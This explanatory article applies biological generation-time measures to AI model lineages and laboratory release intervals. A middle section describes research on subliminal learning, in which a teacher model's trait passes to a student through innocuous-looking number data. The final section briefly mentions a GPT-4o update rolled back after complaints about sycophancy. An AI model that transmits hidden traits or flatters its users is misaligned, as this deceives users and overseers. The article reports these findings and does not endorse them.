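# Measuring generation time in AI model lineages

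## What is a generation, and how can the idea be applied to AI models?

Generation time is roughly the average age of parents when their offspring are born. In humans it is usually between 20 and 30 years. Biologists use it to convert calendar time into generations, because inheritance and selection work from parent to offspring. A century spans about four human generations and more than a thousand fruit fly generations.

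AI models also descend from one another, because developers seldom train from scratch when they can start from a model that already works. Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face*, traced 52,227 published language models back to 299 originals. It therefore makes sense to ask how long a generation lasts in a model lineage, and the answer would help show how quickly traits spread and how often people can select among variants. Applying the measure to models needs care because biology has several definitions of generation time, which give very different values when a population grows fast, and because models reproduce in ways that no animal does.

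### How models descend from one another

A language model is a large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights step by step until the model predicts text well. Developers save copies of the weights during training, and each copy is called a checkpoint. A base model is a model whose trained weights others use as the starting point for a new one.

People change base models in several ways. A fine-tune is a model made by training an existing model further on new data, such as legal documents or a company's support chats. An adapter is a small set of added weights that a developer trains while leaving the base model unchanged, which does a similar job for less money. A quantization is a copy of a model at lower numerical precision, commonly using 8-bit integers, so that it runs on cheaper hardware. A merge combines the weights of two or more models, at its simplest by averaging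 them. Any model made from another's weights in one of these ways is a derivative, and a chain of models, each made from the one before it, is a lineage.

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student gains some of the teacher's abilities even though no weights pass between them.

Much of this happens publicly on Hugging Face, the main public site for model weights. Anyone can download a base model there, alter it and upload the result. According to the site's *Model Cards* documentation, an uploader can name the parent in a field called base_model and specify one of four relations: finetune, adapter, quantized or merge. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, used such entries to draw family trees from a dataset of 1.86 million models. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep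 the weights of their leading models private, so outsiders know when those models were released but little about their parentage.

*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) gives the cleanest formal account. It defines a model tree as a set of models joined by arrows, each representing one fine-tuning. The root was not itself fine-tuned from another model, and every other model has exactly one parent. The paper also assumes that the observer has seen every intermediate model. Both conditions simplify the mathematics, but neither holds in real lineages, because merged models have several parents and developers keep many intermediate models to themselves.

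### Biology's three measures of generation time

Caswell, de Vries and colleagues (2018), in *Age × stage‐classified demographic analysis*, list three measures in common use. All of them rest on the same few quantities:

- x is the age of a parent, here in days.
- l(x) is the share of newborns that survive to age x.
- m(x) is the average number of offspring that a survivor has at age x.
- R0, the net reproductive rate, is the sum of l(x)·m(x) over all ages, which is the average number of offspring in a lifetime. The population grows if R0 is above 1.
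- r is the population's growth rate. In one day the population multiplies by e^r, where e is the constant 2.718.

The growth rate follows from the birth schedule. Parents who are x days old today belong to a group that was born when the whole population was smaller, by a factor of e^(−rx). Their births therefore make up a smaller share of today's births than the schedule alone would suggest. The shares over all ages have to add up to one:

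Σ e^(−rx)·l(x)·m(x) = 1

where Σ means "add up over all ages x". Solving this for r gives the growth rate.

The **renewal time** is the time a population needs to multiply by R0:

T = ln(R0) / r

where ln is the natural logarithm. For a cell that splits in two, R0 is 2, and the renewal time is simply the doubling time of the colony.

The **growing-population mean** is the average age of the parents of all the offspring born today, in a population that has been growing at a steady rate for a long while:

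T = Σ x·e^(−rx)·l(x)·m(x)

The **cohort mean** ignores the rest of the population. It follows one group of newborns through life and averages their age over all the births they ever have:

T = Σ x·l(x)·m(x) / Σ l(x)·m(x)

In a population of constant size, r is zero, so the discount e^(−rx) equals 1 at every age and the two means are equal. The faster the population grows, the more they differ. Caswell and colleagues consider the cohort mean the best guide to the time scale of a life history because it is a property of an individual over its lifetime. *Life-History Traits of the Model Organism Pristionchus pacificus*, a study of a laboratory worm, gives formulas for all three kinds of measure rather than favoring one, because generation time depends on population structure and on how finely one measures time.

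### One base model, five offspring, three answers

An invented base model has five offspring, released 2, 5, 10, 30 and 200 days after it. Each of these numbers is a derivative lag, the number of days from a base model's release to the release of a given derivative. If every model survives, so that l(x) is always 1, and each offspring has five offspring of its own on the same schedule, then R0 is 5. The shares add up to one when r is about 0.243 a day, so the population doubles in just under three days.

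| Parent's age at the birth, x (days) | Share of all births today, e^(−rx) | x·e^(−rx) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.615 | 1.230 |
| 5 | 0.297 | 1.483 |
| 10 | 0.088 | 0.879 |
| 30 | 0.0007 | 0.020 |
| 200 | less than 10^(−21) | practically 0 |
| Sum | 1.000 | 3.61 |

The growing-population mean is the sum in the last column, about 3.6 days. The renewal time is ln(5)/0.243, or about 6.6 days. The cohort mean is (2 + 5 + 10 + 30 + 200)/5, or about 49 days.

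So one family, with perfect records, has a generation time of half a week, a week or seven weeks, depending on the measure. The cohort mean is long because a single late offspring contributes 200 of the 247 days in its numerator. That offspring has almost no effect on the mean for the growing population. By the time a model is 200 days old, its descendants have multiplied so much that births to very young parents far outnumber births to old ones. Over 90% of births are to parents aged 2 or 5 days. The renewal time falls between the two means here. It counts all five offspring through R0 but hardly depends on when the last one arrived. None of the three equals the median lag, which is 10 days.

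The short answers depend on the assumption that every offspring breeds like its parent, which is false for AI models. At a growth rate of 0.243 a day, the invented family would outnumber all 1.86 million models in Laufer and colleagues' dataset in about two months and have more than 10^38 members within a year. Real families don't grow this way. IBM's open language model Granite 3.1 had 18 direct offspring when Laufer and colleagues took their snapshot, 5 of them fine-tunes and 13 quantizations. Only two of the 18, both fine-tunes, had offspring of their own. Across Hugging Face, they found quantizations and adapters far less likely than fine-tunes to branch further. This makes sense for quantizations, which are usually copies for running a model and are poor starting points for new training. Some lines do continue, and *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7% of downloads on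 Hugging Face went to models at least two derivations deep.

Without the assumption, the calculated r no longer holds, and neither do the figures of 3.6 and 6.6 days. The cohort mean of 49 days is unaffected because it uses only the base model's own offspring. However, it includes offspring that have none of their own, which livestock breeders long ago chose to exclude. *PedXylo*, a paper on software for analysing pedigrees, defines the generation interval as the average age of parents at the birth of those offspring that themselves become parents. The software reports the average over all births separately. In the example, the breeders' interval is 10 days if only the day-10 fine-tune has offspring, and 200 days if only the day-200 fine-tune does.

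The choice of definition can change the measured generation time by about a quarter, even in animals with careful pedigrees and a fairly narrow range of breeding ages. *Selective advantage of implementing optimal contributions selection* reports that parents in one livestock population were on average 368 days old at the birth of their first offspring and 415 days old at the birth of the first offspring that the breeders selected. An estimate from the long-run genetic contributions of ancestors gave 468 days. The spread should be much wider for AI models, because a base model can have offspring within days and again years later.

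This long breeding life also means that generations overlap. Some insects breed for a single season and die, so their generations follow one another without overlapping. In humans and most other mammals, grandparents, parents and children are all alive together, and two of those generations sometimes have babies in the same year. Generations of open models also overlap heavily. *The ATOM Report* (2026) tracked which companies' base models people chose for new derivatives on Hugging Face. Qwen, the family from the Chinese company Alibaba, went from 1% of new derivatives in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma each kept about 10% despite few releases over the previous year, so people were still building on older models.

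When generations overlap, a model's place in the family tree doesn't reliably indicate when it was released. A direct offspring of an old Llama model may appear in 2026, two years after a great-great-grandchild of the same model. Dividing a span of years by the number of generations therefore gives a generation time for only one path through the tree, and another path may give a very different figure.

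### What has to count as birth, inheritance, parenthood and death

Biologists have some freedom to decide what counts as a birth when they measure generation time. Some plants reproduce by splitting, for example, and a split may count as reproduction for one biological question and as growth for another. *A General Formula for the Generation Time* (Bienvenu, Demetrius and Legendre, 2013) defines generation time for any life cycle that can be drawn as stages joined by arrows, provided that every stage can eventually lead to every other. Some arrows stand for survival or growth and others for reproduction, and the researcher decides which are births. If we trace an individual's ancestry backwards one time step at a time, the generation time is one divided by the fraction of steps that are births. For the teasel, a thistle-like plant, births make up about 34% of the yearly steps, so the generation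 time is 1/0.34, or about 2.9 years.

The same problem is more severe in model training. *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers* (2025) tested methods for working out which model descends from which. One experiment used checkpoints from a single fine-tuning run and treated each as the child of the one before it. This is a sensible way to test a detection method, but it would not work as a definition of birth, because the generation time would then depend on how often the training program saves a checkpoint.

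The serious candidates for a model's date of birth are the end of training and public release. The end of training is closer to biology because the developer can start making offspring from the new weights that day, even if no one outside has heard of the model. But only insiders know that date, while public release leaves a record. Laufer and colleagues dated models on Hugging Face by the creation date the site logs for each one, which is accurate for uploads after 2 March 2022.

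The choice between completion and release dates matters little if the delay between them is steady. If parent and offspring are each released 60 days after completion, the gap between their releases equals the gap between their completions. The two measures can differ when delays vary, or when a company trains three generations in a row and releases only the last, so that the public record shows one generation instead of three. For fine-tunes by outsiders, the parent's release is the right date to use, since nobody outside the company could have started earlier.

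A model can inherit traits from an earlier model through copied weights, which are the obvious channel, through distilled outputs, or through data and a training recipe. The family trees on Hugging Face regularly record only copied weights. Suppose a company trains its next flagship model from random starting weights, using a cleaned-up version of the old data, an improved version of the old training code, and a large body of text that the previous model wrote. By weights alone, the new model has no parent. Most people would still call it a descendant, and there is a good case for doing so, since it resembles its predecessor through the other two channels.

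Distillation can transmit traits that no one meant to copy. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues showed an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a typical case, in which a researcher instructs a teacher model to be obsessed with cats, has it continue lists of numbers such as 845, 778, 982, and then fine-tunes a student on those numbers. The numbers never mention cats, but when asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes says it is the cat. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), traits related to the teacher's also became more likely in the student, and the traits that changed together formed clear clusters.

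This hidden channel partly follows the visible one. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), the effect is most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model, although a broad enough set of training questions can carry traits between unrelated models. How general the effect is remains disputed. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a popular method for training adapters. If that is right, the hidden transfer of quirks is narrower than it first appeared, but distillation still transfers abilities in the ordinary way.

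The recipe channel is harder to identify. Laufer and colleagues found one trace of it in the descriptive records that accompany fine-tunes. Siblings resembled each other more than either resembled the parent, the reverse of what random copying errors would produce. They concluded that changes run in a common direction. Shared tools probably explain part of this, since the documentation of about 30% of derivatives contains a phrase indicating that software generated it. The comparison covers labels and documentation, so it is better evidence of common habits among developers than of common behaviour among models.

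Counting generations by copied weights is the practical choice for open derivatives because the records exist. Companies rarely publish the information needed to do the same for their successive flagship models. Outsiders can instead measure the release interval, which is the time between two successive releases, whether or not one descends from the other. This interval approximates a generation time only if each release is the main parent of the next, through weights or any other channel.

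Human demographers often avoid the problem of two parents by counting only mothers and daughters. *PedXylo* keeps both sexes and reports four separate figures, from father–son to mother–daughter. Models have no sexes, so neither method carries over directly. A merge released on day 100 might have one parent released on day 0 and another on day 90. The parents are then 100 and 10 days old, and their plain average age is 55 days. If the merge is 70% the older model and 30% the younger, the weighted average is 73 days. Someone interested in how quickly a new trait can travel might prefer to use only the younger parent's age, 10 days. The plain average seems the most workable, if only because the base_model field on Hugging Face lists parents without their proportions. R0 needs a matching rule that credits each parent with half an offspring, or the population will seem to grow faster than it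 does.

Whether merges are common enough to matter depends on which models one studies. Laufer and colleagues found them considerably rarer on Hugging Face than other kinds of derivative, but *Model Merging* (2026) estimates that they make up roughly 30% of the models on the site's Open LLM leaderboard, a public ranking by test scores. Both findings can be true because the site as a whole is full of routine copies and fine-tunes, while merging suits people chasing a high score. It can require only a choice of mixing proportions and a consumer-grade computer. A lineage traced through high-scoring models will therefore often include models with two parents.

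**Death.** In animals, l(x) falls to zero as the cohort dies, but model weights do not age. A base model from 2023 can have offspring in 2033 if someone still has a copy and a reason to use it. Taken literally, this means setting l(x) to 1 forever, as in the example above. The cohort mean is then never final, because later offspring can still change it. A sixth offspring on day 1,000 would raise it from 49 days to 208. *PedXylo* warns that breeders should interpret the generation interval only for cohorts that have finished reproducing, and we can never be certain that a cohort of models has finished.

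A model can stop having offspring while its weights still exist, because the owner withdraws it, the licence changes, or people move to something better. A fixed window is a cleaner cutoff than the date of the last known derivative, which keeps moving for as long as the model attracts any interest. Counting only offspring from the first 100 days excludes the last of the original five and gives a cohort mean of about 12 days. That mean can't be interpreted without knowing the window, and two base models are comparable only if both have been out for the full window.

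### Other things that people call a generation

Version numbers are the most likely source of confusion. Ajibode and colleagues found 148 different naming practices among language models on Hugging Face. About 41% of the changes to weight files appeared in neither the names nor the documentation. Models with a new major version number averaged 31 changes, compared with 10 for those with a new minor version number, but the kinds of change did not differ significantly. Ajibode and colleagues concluded that developers often choose the numbers arbitrarily. Hugging Face records versions separately from descent. An uploader can enter a newer model in a field called new_version, and the site then shows visitors a link to it. The link identifies the newer model as a replacement, whether it was built from the older model's weights or from something else.

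In the industry, "generation" also often means a large jump in training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Models on either side of a jump may share no weights, and there may be dozens of parent–offspring links between one jump and the next.

Studies of model collapse use "generation" in yet another way. Model collapse is the decline in quality that can occur when models train on the output of earlier models. An experimenter trains one model on human data, a second on the first one's output, and a third on the second's, and numbers the rounds as generations. The models have true parent–offspring links through distilled outputs, but the time between generations reflects only how long the experiment took, not how often people replace models in ordinary use.

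### Selection rounds

Generation time measures the pace of descent, and descent alone does not improve anything. For that, somebody or something has to choose. A selection round is one cycle with three parts:

1. Variation: developers make several variants.
2. Comparison: the variants face a common test, or compete for the same users.
3. Retention: some variants survive as the starting point for the next cycle.

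A developer might complete a round by making twenty fine-tunes of one base model, giving them all the same exam, and starting the next batch from the best one. The last step, retention, is the easiest to miss. If the developer sells the best fine-tune but starts the next batch from the old base model, they have chosen a product without accumulating any improvements in the lineage.

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, base their mathematical model of adaptation on the same cycle of generating variants, evaluating them and retaining the best. Their table of biological terms and AI equivalents matches offspring to modified models or agents, and a generation to a "model or agent improvement cycle", which is the same as a selection round. The mathematical model measures time in cycles and doesn't specify how many days a cycle lasts, so any statement about adaptation per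 year needs a separate estimate of cycle length.

The comparison can happen without anyone planning it. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, use a distinction by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry between "breeder" settings, where humans control the process, and open "ecosystem" settings. In a breeder setting, a round has a beginning and an end because someone runs the test and picks the winner. On an open site, thousands of users make the comparison by downloading one fine-tune and ignoring another, and the next developer may start from a popular one at any time. Rounds there overlap, as generations do, so any count of them is rougher.

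Selection rounds and generations can occur at very different rates. A laboratory that publishes two models a year may complete dozens of selection rounds between releases, on variants that outsiders never see. A thousand fine-tunes uploaded in the same week are a thousand births, but they don't make up a selection round unless someone compares them and builds on the best.

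## How often do frontier laboratories release a successor model?

Between February 2025 and early December 2026, Anthropic put a new model at the top of its public range every 62 days on average, OpenAI every 70 days, and Google about every 129 days. These figures are release intervals rather than generation times. They are much longer than the gaps of about a week cited in commentary, which count releases across the whole industry.

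### Release dates at three laboratories

The table below covers Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini. It includes a model if it had a new name, handled general work, and was the top model in its company's range when it first became available to ordinary customers. This excludes cheaper companion models, coding versions and "pro" modes that use more computing time on each answer.

Most of the Claude dates come from Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) and *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), and most of the GPT dates come from OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026). The earliest Claude dates and the Gemini dates up to February 2026 come from Epoch AI, a research group that scores models on a common capability index. The GPT-6.2 date comes from Rojas's *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (2026), and the Gemini 4 Carbon date comes from Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release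 Notes* (2026), a copy of Google's notes for developers.

| Claude | Days since last | GPT | Days since last | Gemini | Days since last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7 Sonnet, 24 Feb 2025 | – | GPT-4.5, 27 Feb 2025 | – | 2.0 Pro, 5 Feb 2025 | – |
| Opus 4, 22 May 2025 | 87 | o3, 16 Apr 2025 | 48 | 2.5 Pro, 31 Mar 2025 | 54 |
| Opus 4.1, 5 Aug 2025 | 75 | GPT-5, 7 Aug 2025 | 113 | 3 Pro, 18 Nov 2025 | 232 |
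| Sonnet 4.5, 29 Sep 2025 | 55 | GPT-5.1, 13 Nov 2025 | 98 | 3.1 Pro, 19 Feb 2026 | 93 |
| Opus 4.5, 24 Nov 2025 | 56 | GPT-5.2, 11 Dec 2025 | 28 | 4 Argon, 13 Oct 2026 | 236 |
| Opus 4.6, 5 Feb 2026 | 73 | GPT-5.4, 5 Mar 2026 | 84 | 4 Carbon, 10 Nov 2026 | 28 |
| Opus 4.7, 16 Apr 2026 | 70 | GPT-5.5, 23 Apr 2026 | 49 | | |
| Opus 4.8, 28 May 2026 | 42 | GPT-5.6 Sol, 9 Jul 2026 | 77 | | |
| Fable 5, 9 Jun 2026 | 12 | GPT-6 Astra, 3 Sep 2026 | 56 | | |
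| Fable 5.1, 1 Sep 2026 | 84 | GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 Nov 2026 | 75 | | |
| Fable 5.2, 9 Nov 2026 | 69 | | | | |
| **Mean** | **62** | | **70** | | **129** |
| **Median** | **69.5** | | **75** | | **93** |

Some of these entries are judgement calls. Sonnet 4.5 is included, although Sonnet is Anthropic's middle tier, because the company called it the best coding model in the world at release. GPT-5.3 is excluded because OpenAI released it only as a coding model and a fast chat model. Including the coding model, released on 5 February 2026, would split an 84-day gap into gaps of 56 and 28 days and lower OpenAI's mean gap to 63 days.

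Google is the hardest case. It released no new top-tier model between February and October 2026, and Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) quotes a Reuters report that Argon came after months of delays. But Google kept releasing models in its faster, cheaper Flash tier during that time. In August, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 157.1 on Epoch AI's index, above the higher-tier 3.1 Pro's 154.6. Treating 3.7 Flash as Google's leading model would split the 236-day gap into gaps of 175 and 61 days and give Google a mean of 107 days.

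Launch dates can also be ambiguous. Google's Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced Argon in *Gemini 4 Argon* on 30 September, when only selected cybersecurity teams could use it. Kavukcuoglu announced its general release in a second post on 13 October. Google announced Carbon two weeks later, according to Newsroom America's *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon, Genie 4 World Model* (2026). The two models are about 27 days apart by announcement and 28 by general release, but mixing the two measures by counting from Argon's general release to Carbon's announcement gives 14.

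### How the counting rule changes the answer

Claude has the most complete record, so it shows the effect of the rule best. All the averages below cover February 2025 to November 2026, with models launched on the same day counted as one release.

| What counts as a release | Number of gaps | Average gap (days) |
|---|---|---|
| A new whole number (Claude 4 to Claude 5) | 1 | 383 |
| A new Sonnet | 5 | 116 |
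| A new Opus | 7 | 70 |
| A new top model | 10 | 62 |
| Any newly named model | 17 | 37 |

The longest average is ten times the shortest. The time between whole-number versions is similar across companies, at 392 days from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra and 329 days from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 4 Argon. Counting updates that a company makes to a model without renaming it would further shorten the interval in the last row.

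Whether releases appear to have sped up also depends on the counting rule. Counting every newly named Claude model, the average gap fell from 55 days in 2025 to 29 in 2026. Counting only top models, it fell from 68 to 58, and OpenAI's equivalent figure barely changed, from 72 to 68. Anthropic released twelve named models in 2026 up to November, and six of them were its top model when released. The rest were new models in the cheaper tiers and Opus models, which ranked second after Fable's release. A company that renews each of four tiers every 120 days releases a model every 30 days on average.

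### Why a pooled gap is not a generation time

The best-known figures pool releases from many companies. Segreto (2026), in *The Release Clock*, counted flagship text and reasoning models from seven laboratories and found average gaps between releases of 38 days in 2023, 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 8 in the first half of 2026. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026), an automatically generated report, covered 223 releases from ten laboratories and gave gaps of 17.4 days in 2023, 6.6 in 2024 and 4.3 in 2025.

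A pooled gap shrinks whenever more companies join, even if each keeps its old pace. Suppose five laboratories each release a model every 60 days, evenly staggered. The industry then produces one every 12 days. With ten laboratories it produces one every 6 days, though no lineage has sped up. In general, rates add and gaps don't:

pooled gap = 1 / (1/g₁ + 1/g₂ + … + 1/gₙ)

where g₁ to gₙ are the average gaps at each of n laboratories. Putting in 62, 70 and 129 days for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gives 26 days. A direct count agrees, since the 27 releases in the first table span 650 days, or 25 days per gap. None of the three companies averaged anything close to that.

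Segreto also attributes the short industry-wide gap between releases largely to this "composition effect". The effect explains less of the gap's fall since 2024, because Anthropic and OpenAI each appear to have sped up roughly as much as the industry as a whole. In Segreto's data, the industry-wide gap shrank 3.6-fold between 2024 and early 2026, while Anthropic's shrank fourfold, from 116 days to 29, and OpenAI's about threefold, from 103 to 35.

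At least at Anthropic, much of that apparent speedup again comes from the widening range of models. The dates in Anthropic's notes match Segreto's figures of 55 days between releases in 2025 and 29 in early 2026 if you count every named model, including the small Haiku, and leave out the 73-day gap that spans the new year. Including that gap raises the early-2026 figure from 29 days to 36.

Counting only models that took the outright lead on a benchmark index doesn't produce a consistent figure either. In Keenable's analysis, the average of the latest five gaps between such models fell from 147 days at the end of 2024 to 16 at the end of 2025, then rose to 28 by July 2026. On Epoch AI's index, which combines different tests, the average for the five gaps up to the end of 2025 was 48 days, three times Keenable's figure.

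Some sources also omit releases. Segreto wrote in July 2026 that Meta had shipped no frontier language model since Llama 4 in April 2025, and SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) lists no Meta releases for the previous year. But Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark on 8 April 2026, with a score close to that of Google's best model at the time. Pooled counts are good enough to show that the industry has become busier, but they are poor evidence about any single lineage.

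### From release interval to generation time

A complete record of one company's release dates doesn't show which models descend from which. Suppose a company releases a base model on day 0 and trains it further in two separate projects, releasing one result on day 60 and the other on day 120. The release interval is 60 days, but the parent was 60 days old at the first of these later releases and 120 days old at the second, so the generation time, measured as mean parental age, is 90 days. If the company had instead built the day-120 model from the day-60 model, each parent would have been 60 days old and the generation time would equal the release interval.

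The difference grows with the length of the series. For the six top Claude models that followed Opus 4, from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.8, the generation time is 62 days if each model descends from the one before. If Anthropic instead trained all six from the base model underneath Opus 4, and we date that base by Opus 4's release, the parent's age rises from 75 days at the first release to 371 at the last, with a mean of 225 days. For the five top GPT models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the same two assumptions give 67 and 206 days. Both family trees are hypothetical, and the true generation time could lie between the two estimates, or outside that range if a company trained a new base partway through the series.

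The companies' disclosures mostly concern variants of a single release. OpenAI describes GPT-5.2-Codex as a version of GPT-5.2 optimised for coding, so GPT-5.2 is probably its parent, with a lag of 34 days. It describes GPT-5.1-Codex the same way, but released it on the same day as GPT-5.1. It released gpt-oss-safeguard, a safety model built on its open model gpt-oss, 85 days after gpt-oss. The phrase "a version of" doesn't always mean new weights. OpenAI also uses it for GPT-5 pro, which it says uses more computing power to think harder.

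The links between successively numbered models are vaguer. OpenAI introduced GPT-5.2 as the newest flagship in the GPT-5 family, but didn't say whether its training began from GPT-5.1, GPT-5 or an unreleased model. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI credits advances in pretraining (the first and longest stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text), reinforcement learning and alignment, which suggests but doesn't establish that it trained a new base model.

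Anthropic called Opus 4.1 an incremental update to Opus 4, which is about as close as its release notes come to stating descent. OODA Loop's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that those two models share a base and differ in their safety restrictions. This makes them siblings, so they can't be used to measure the time between generations. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the earlier Fable releases but does not identify a parent model. Since October 2026, Anthropic has given developers a data field called "line", which returns "opus" for both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The field groups models by product tier and contains no information about weights, so it does not establish lineage.

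Haiku 5.5 was released 357 days after Haiku 4.5 and, according to Anthropic's platform notes, has a different tokenizer, the component that splits text into the units a model reads. A model learns its weights for one particular set of units, so replacing the tokenizer usually means pretraining afresh, although developers can adapt old weights with some effort. Haiku 5.5 therefore probably isn't a simple continuation of Haiku 4.5, despite the shared name.

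### Why releases have become more frequent

Over the longer term, the interval between OpenAI's major releases has shortened. OpenAI took 877 days to get from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and 392 to get from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra.

**More training after pretraining** is probably the largest single cause of the pace of releases. Once a company has finished an expensive base model, it can train it further several times and release each result without repeating the first stage. OpenAI's o1 series, trained with reinforcement learning to reason through problems, showed from September 2024 how much a company could gain this way. The release pattern is consistent with this explanation, since each whole version number lasts about a year, and Anthropic and OpenAI each released six or seven top models within that year. However, the companies don't disclose which base model each release was built on, and the same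 pattern would appear if they had replaced the base midway.

Finer version numbering would produce more releases from the same amount of progress. Segreto suggests that part of the latest halving came from laboratories no longer holding improvements back for an annual flagship, a change they can make only once. Some releases do appear to add little. GPT-5.1 scored 149.6 on Epoch AI's index, against 150.0 for GPT-5. But if finer numbering were the only cause, recent steps should be consistently smaller than older ones. The five steps from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 2.2 points each, while the fourteen months from GPT-4 to GPT-4o added only 2.6 in total.

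Competition affects when laboratories release models. GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5 came out within 11 days of each other in November 2025, and Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Carbon and GPT-6.2 Astra within 8 days a year later. Clusters like these suggest that companies hurry or hold back finished models in response to rivals. This can move a launch by weeks, but it doesn't create additional models. Segreto argues, without supporting data, that any laboratory that slows down loses customers within a quarter. Google's long wait for Argon shows that competitive pressure alone can't make a model ready. Competition can also distort how outsiders judge a laboratory's pace. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* describes OpenAI as having fallen behind its rivals' breakneck cadence, but Astra reached developers 56 days after GPT-5.6, a shorter gap than OpenAI's average.

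More money and staff let a company work on several models at once. If one team needs 120 days to produce a model, two teams starting 60 days apart can release one every 60 days. This halves the release interval, although each model still takes 120 days to make. The public record does not show whether a shorter interval comes from overlapping work or from faster development of each model.

**AI tools that speed up the laboratories' own work** are the most consequential explanation, because the effect could compound. On 19 June 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school who writes about AI, argued that even limited self-improvement by AI should lead laboratories to release models and products more often. He thought this was already happening at Anthropic and OpenAI and nowhere else. The next day SwiftAlerts checked the claim against a count of major releases over the previous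 four quarters. It found six at Anthropic, five at OpenAI, four at Google and two at the Chinese company DeepSeek. The counts for Anthropic and OpenAI correspond to gaps of 61 and 73 days, very close to the averages in the table above, and both companies had at least doubled their rate since 2023.

The proposed mechanism is that engineers use current models to help build their successors. Anthropic's engineers use Claude Code, its programming tool, to write the software that trains and tests the next Claude, and OpenAI's use its equivalent, Codex. The model stays frozen between releases, so the improvement happens in the organisation. SwiftAlerts also presents the counterargument that spending and headcount could produce the same curve, in which case the lead would not compound. It accepts that release counts can't distinguish between these explanations.

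There is some direct evidence that AI coding tools help. Newsroom America's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026) reports that Google's software engineers submitted over 35% more code written with AI agents when they used Argon, and had to withdraw almost a third fewer changes. But faster programming doesn't shorten the wait for chips to train a model, or the time a safety test takes.

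Releases since June give Mollick's observation mixed support. The gaps between top models did not shrink. Anthropic's next two were 84 and 69 days, and OpenAI's next three were 77, 56 and 75. Counting all named models is fairer, because Mollick was talking about products as well as models, and Anthropic released one every 22 days between the end of June and 9 November. The claim that other laboratories were not speeding up has less support. Google released four Gemini 4 models in the 36 days from 13 October. The gaps between successive Kimi models from the Chinese company Moonshot were 117, 82, 83, 53 and 34 days from July 2025 to July 2026, counting one model aimed at coding.

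An acceleration this widespread is better explained by causes that all the laboratories share, such as repeated training on an existing base, than by a feedback loop at only two of them. AI tools could still be contributing, since other companies have their own coding tools. A better test would measure how long comparable training projects take at one laboratory, from start to finished model, with the number of staff and chips held constant.

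## How often does a deployed model change between named releases?

A model can change while its name stays the same, so intervals between named releases don't reflect every change. In GPT-4o's first year as a ChatGPT model, OpenAI gave it a major update about every ten weeks. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, can replace its coding model Composer every five hours.

### Snapshots and moving names

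Developers who call a model from their own software through an API can often ask for a dated snapshot, such as gpt-4o-2024-05-13, whose weights stay fixed. Other names are aliases, which point to the newest version. OpenAI's alias chatgpt-4o-latest, available from August 2024, gave developers the version of GPT-4o that was running in ChatGPT at the time. The programmer Willison (2025) thought it was risky to build software on this alias because the model tended to change without warning. Names like this are still in use, and in autumn 2026 OpenAI announced in its changelog that it would regularly update the snapshot underneath one of its products.

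GPT-4o is the best-known case of a model that kept its name while its weights changed. The table lists the updates that OpenAI documented in 2025.

| Date | What OpenAI changed | Days since previous entry |
|---|---|---|
| 29 Jan 2025 | More recent knowledge, better analysis of images | – |
| 27 Mar 2025 | Instruction following, coding, clearer style | 57 |
| 25 Apr 2025 | Saving of memories, science and maths problems | 29 |
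| 29 Apr 2025 | Return to the previous version | 4 |

The April dates come from OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, and the March date from *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2025), a copy of the company's announcement on its developer forum. The January date comes from Zenken's *ChatGPT's Knowledge Cutoff Has Moved to June 2024* (2025), which summarises OpenAI's note, and Epoch AI's *GPT-4o (Jan 2025)* gives the same date.

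OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) counts five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since its launch in May 2024. Five updates in about fifty weeks is one every ten weeks, the same as the average 70-day gap between OpenAI's top models. The true number of changes was probably higher. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) says the April update came, as usual, without an official changelog, and OpenAI later admitted that its notes had included too little information.

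Some changes in behaviour involve no new weights. On 12 May 2025 OpenAI edited GPT-4o's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, so that it would call the image generator more reliably. In early 2026 the company adjusted how long GPT-5.2 thinks before answering and accidentally lowered one setting in the process. Users may notice such changes as much as they would a retrained model, but the changes are not births because the weights stay the same.

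It is also unclear whether each version of GPT-4o descended from the one before. OpenAI describes every update as new post-training (the stages that follow pretraining), and its account of post-training starts with a pretrained base model. If OpenAI returned to the same base each time, the March and April versions were siblings, and the 29 days between them were a release interval, not a generation time. The January version may have had a different base, because its knowledge cutoff moved from November 2023 to June 2024, and developers usually add that much knowledge through further pretraining.

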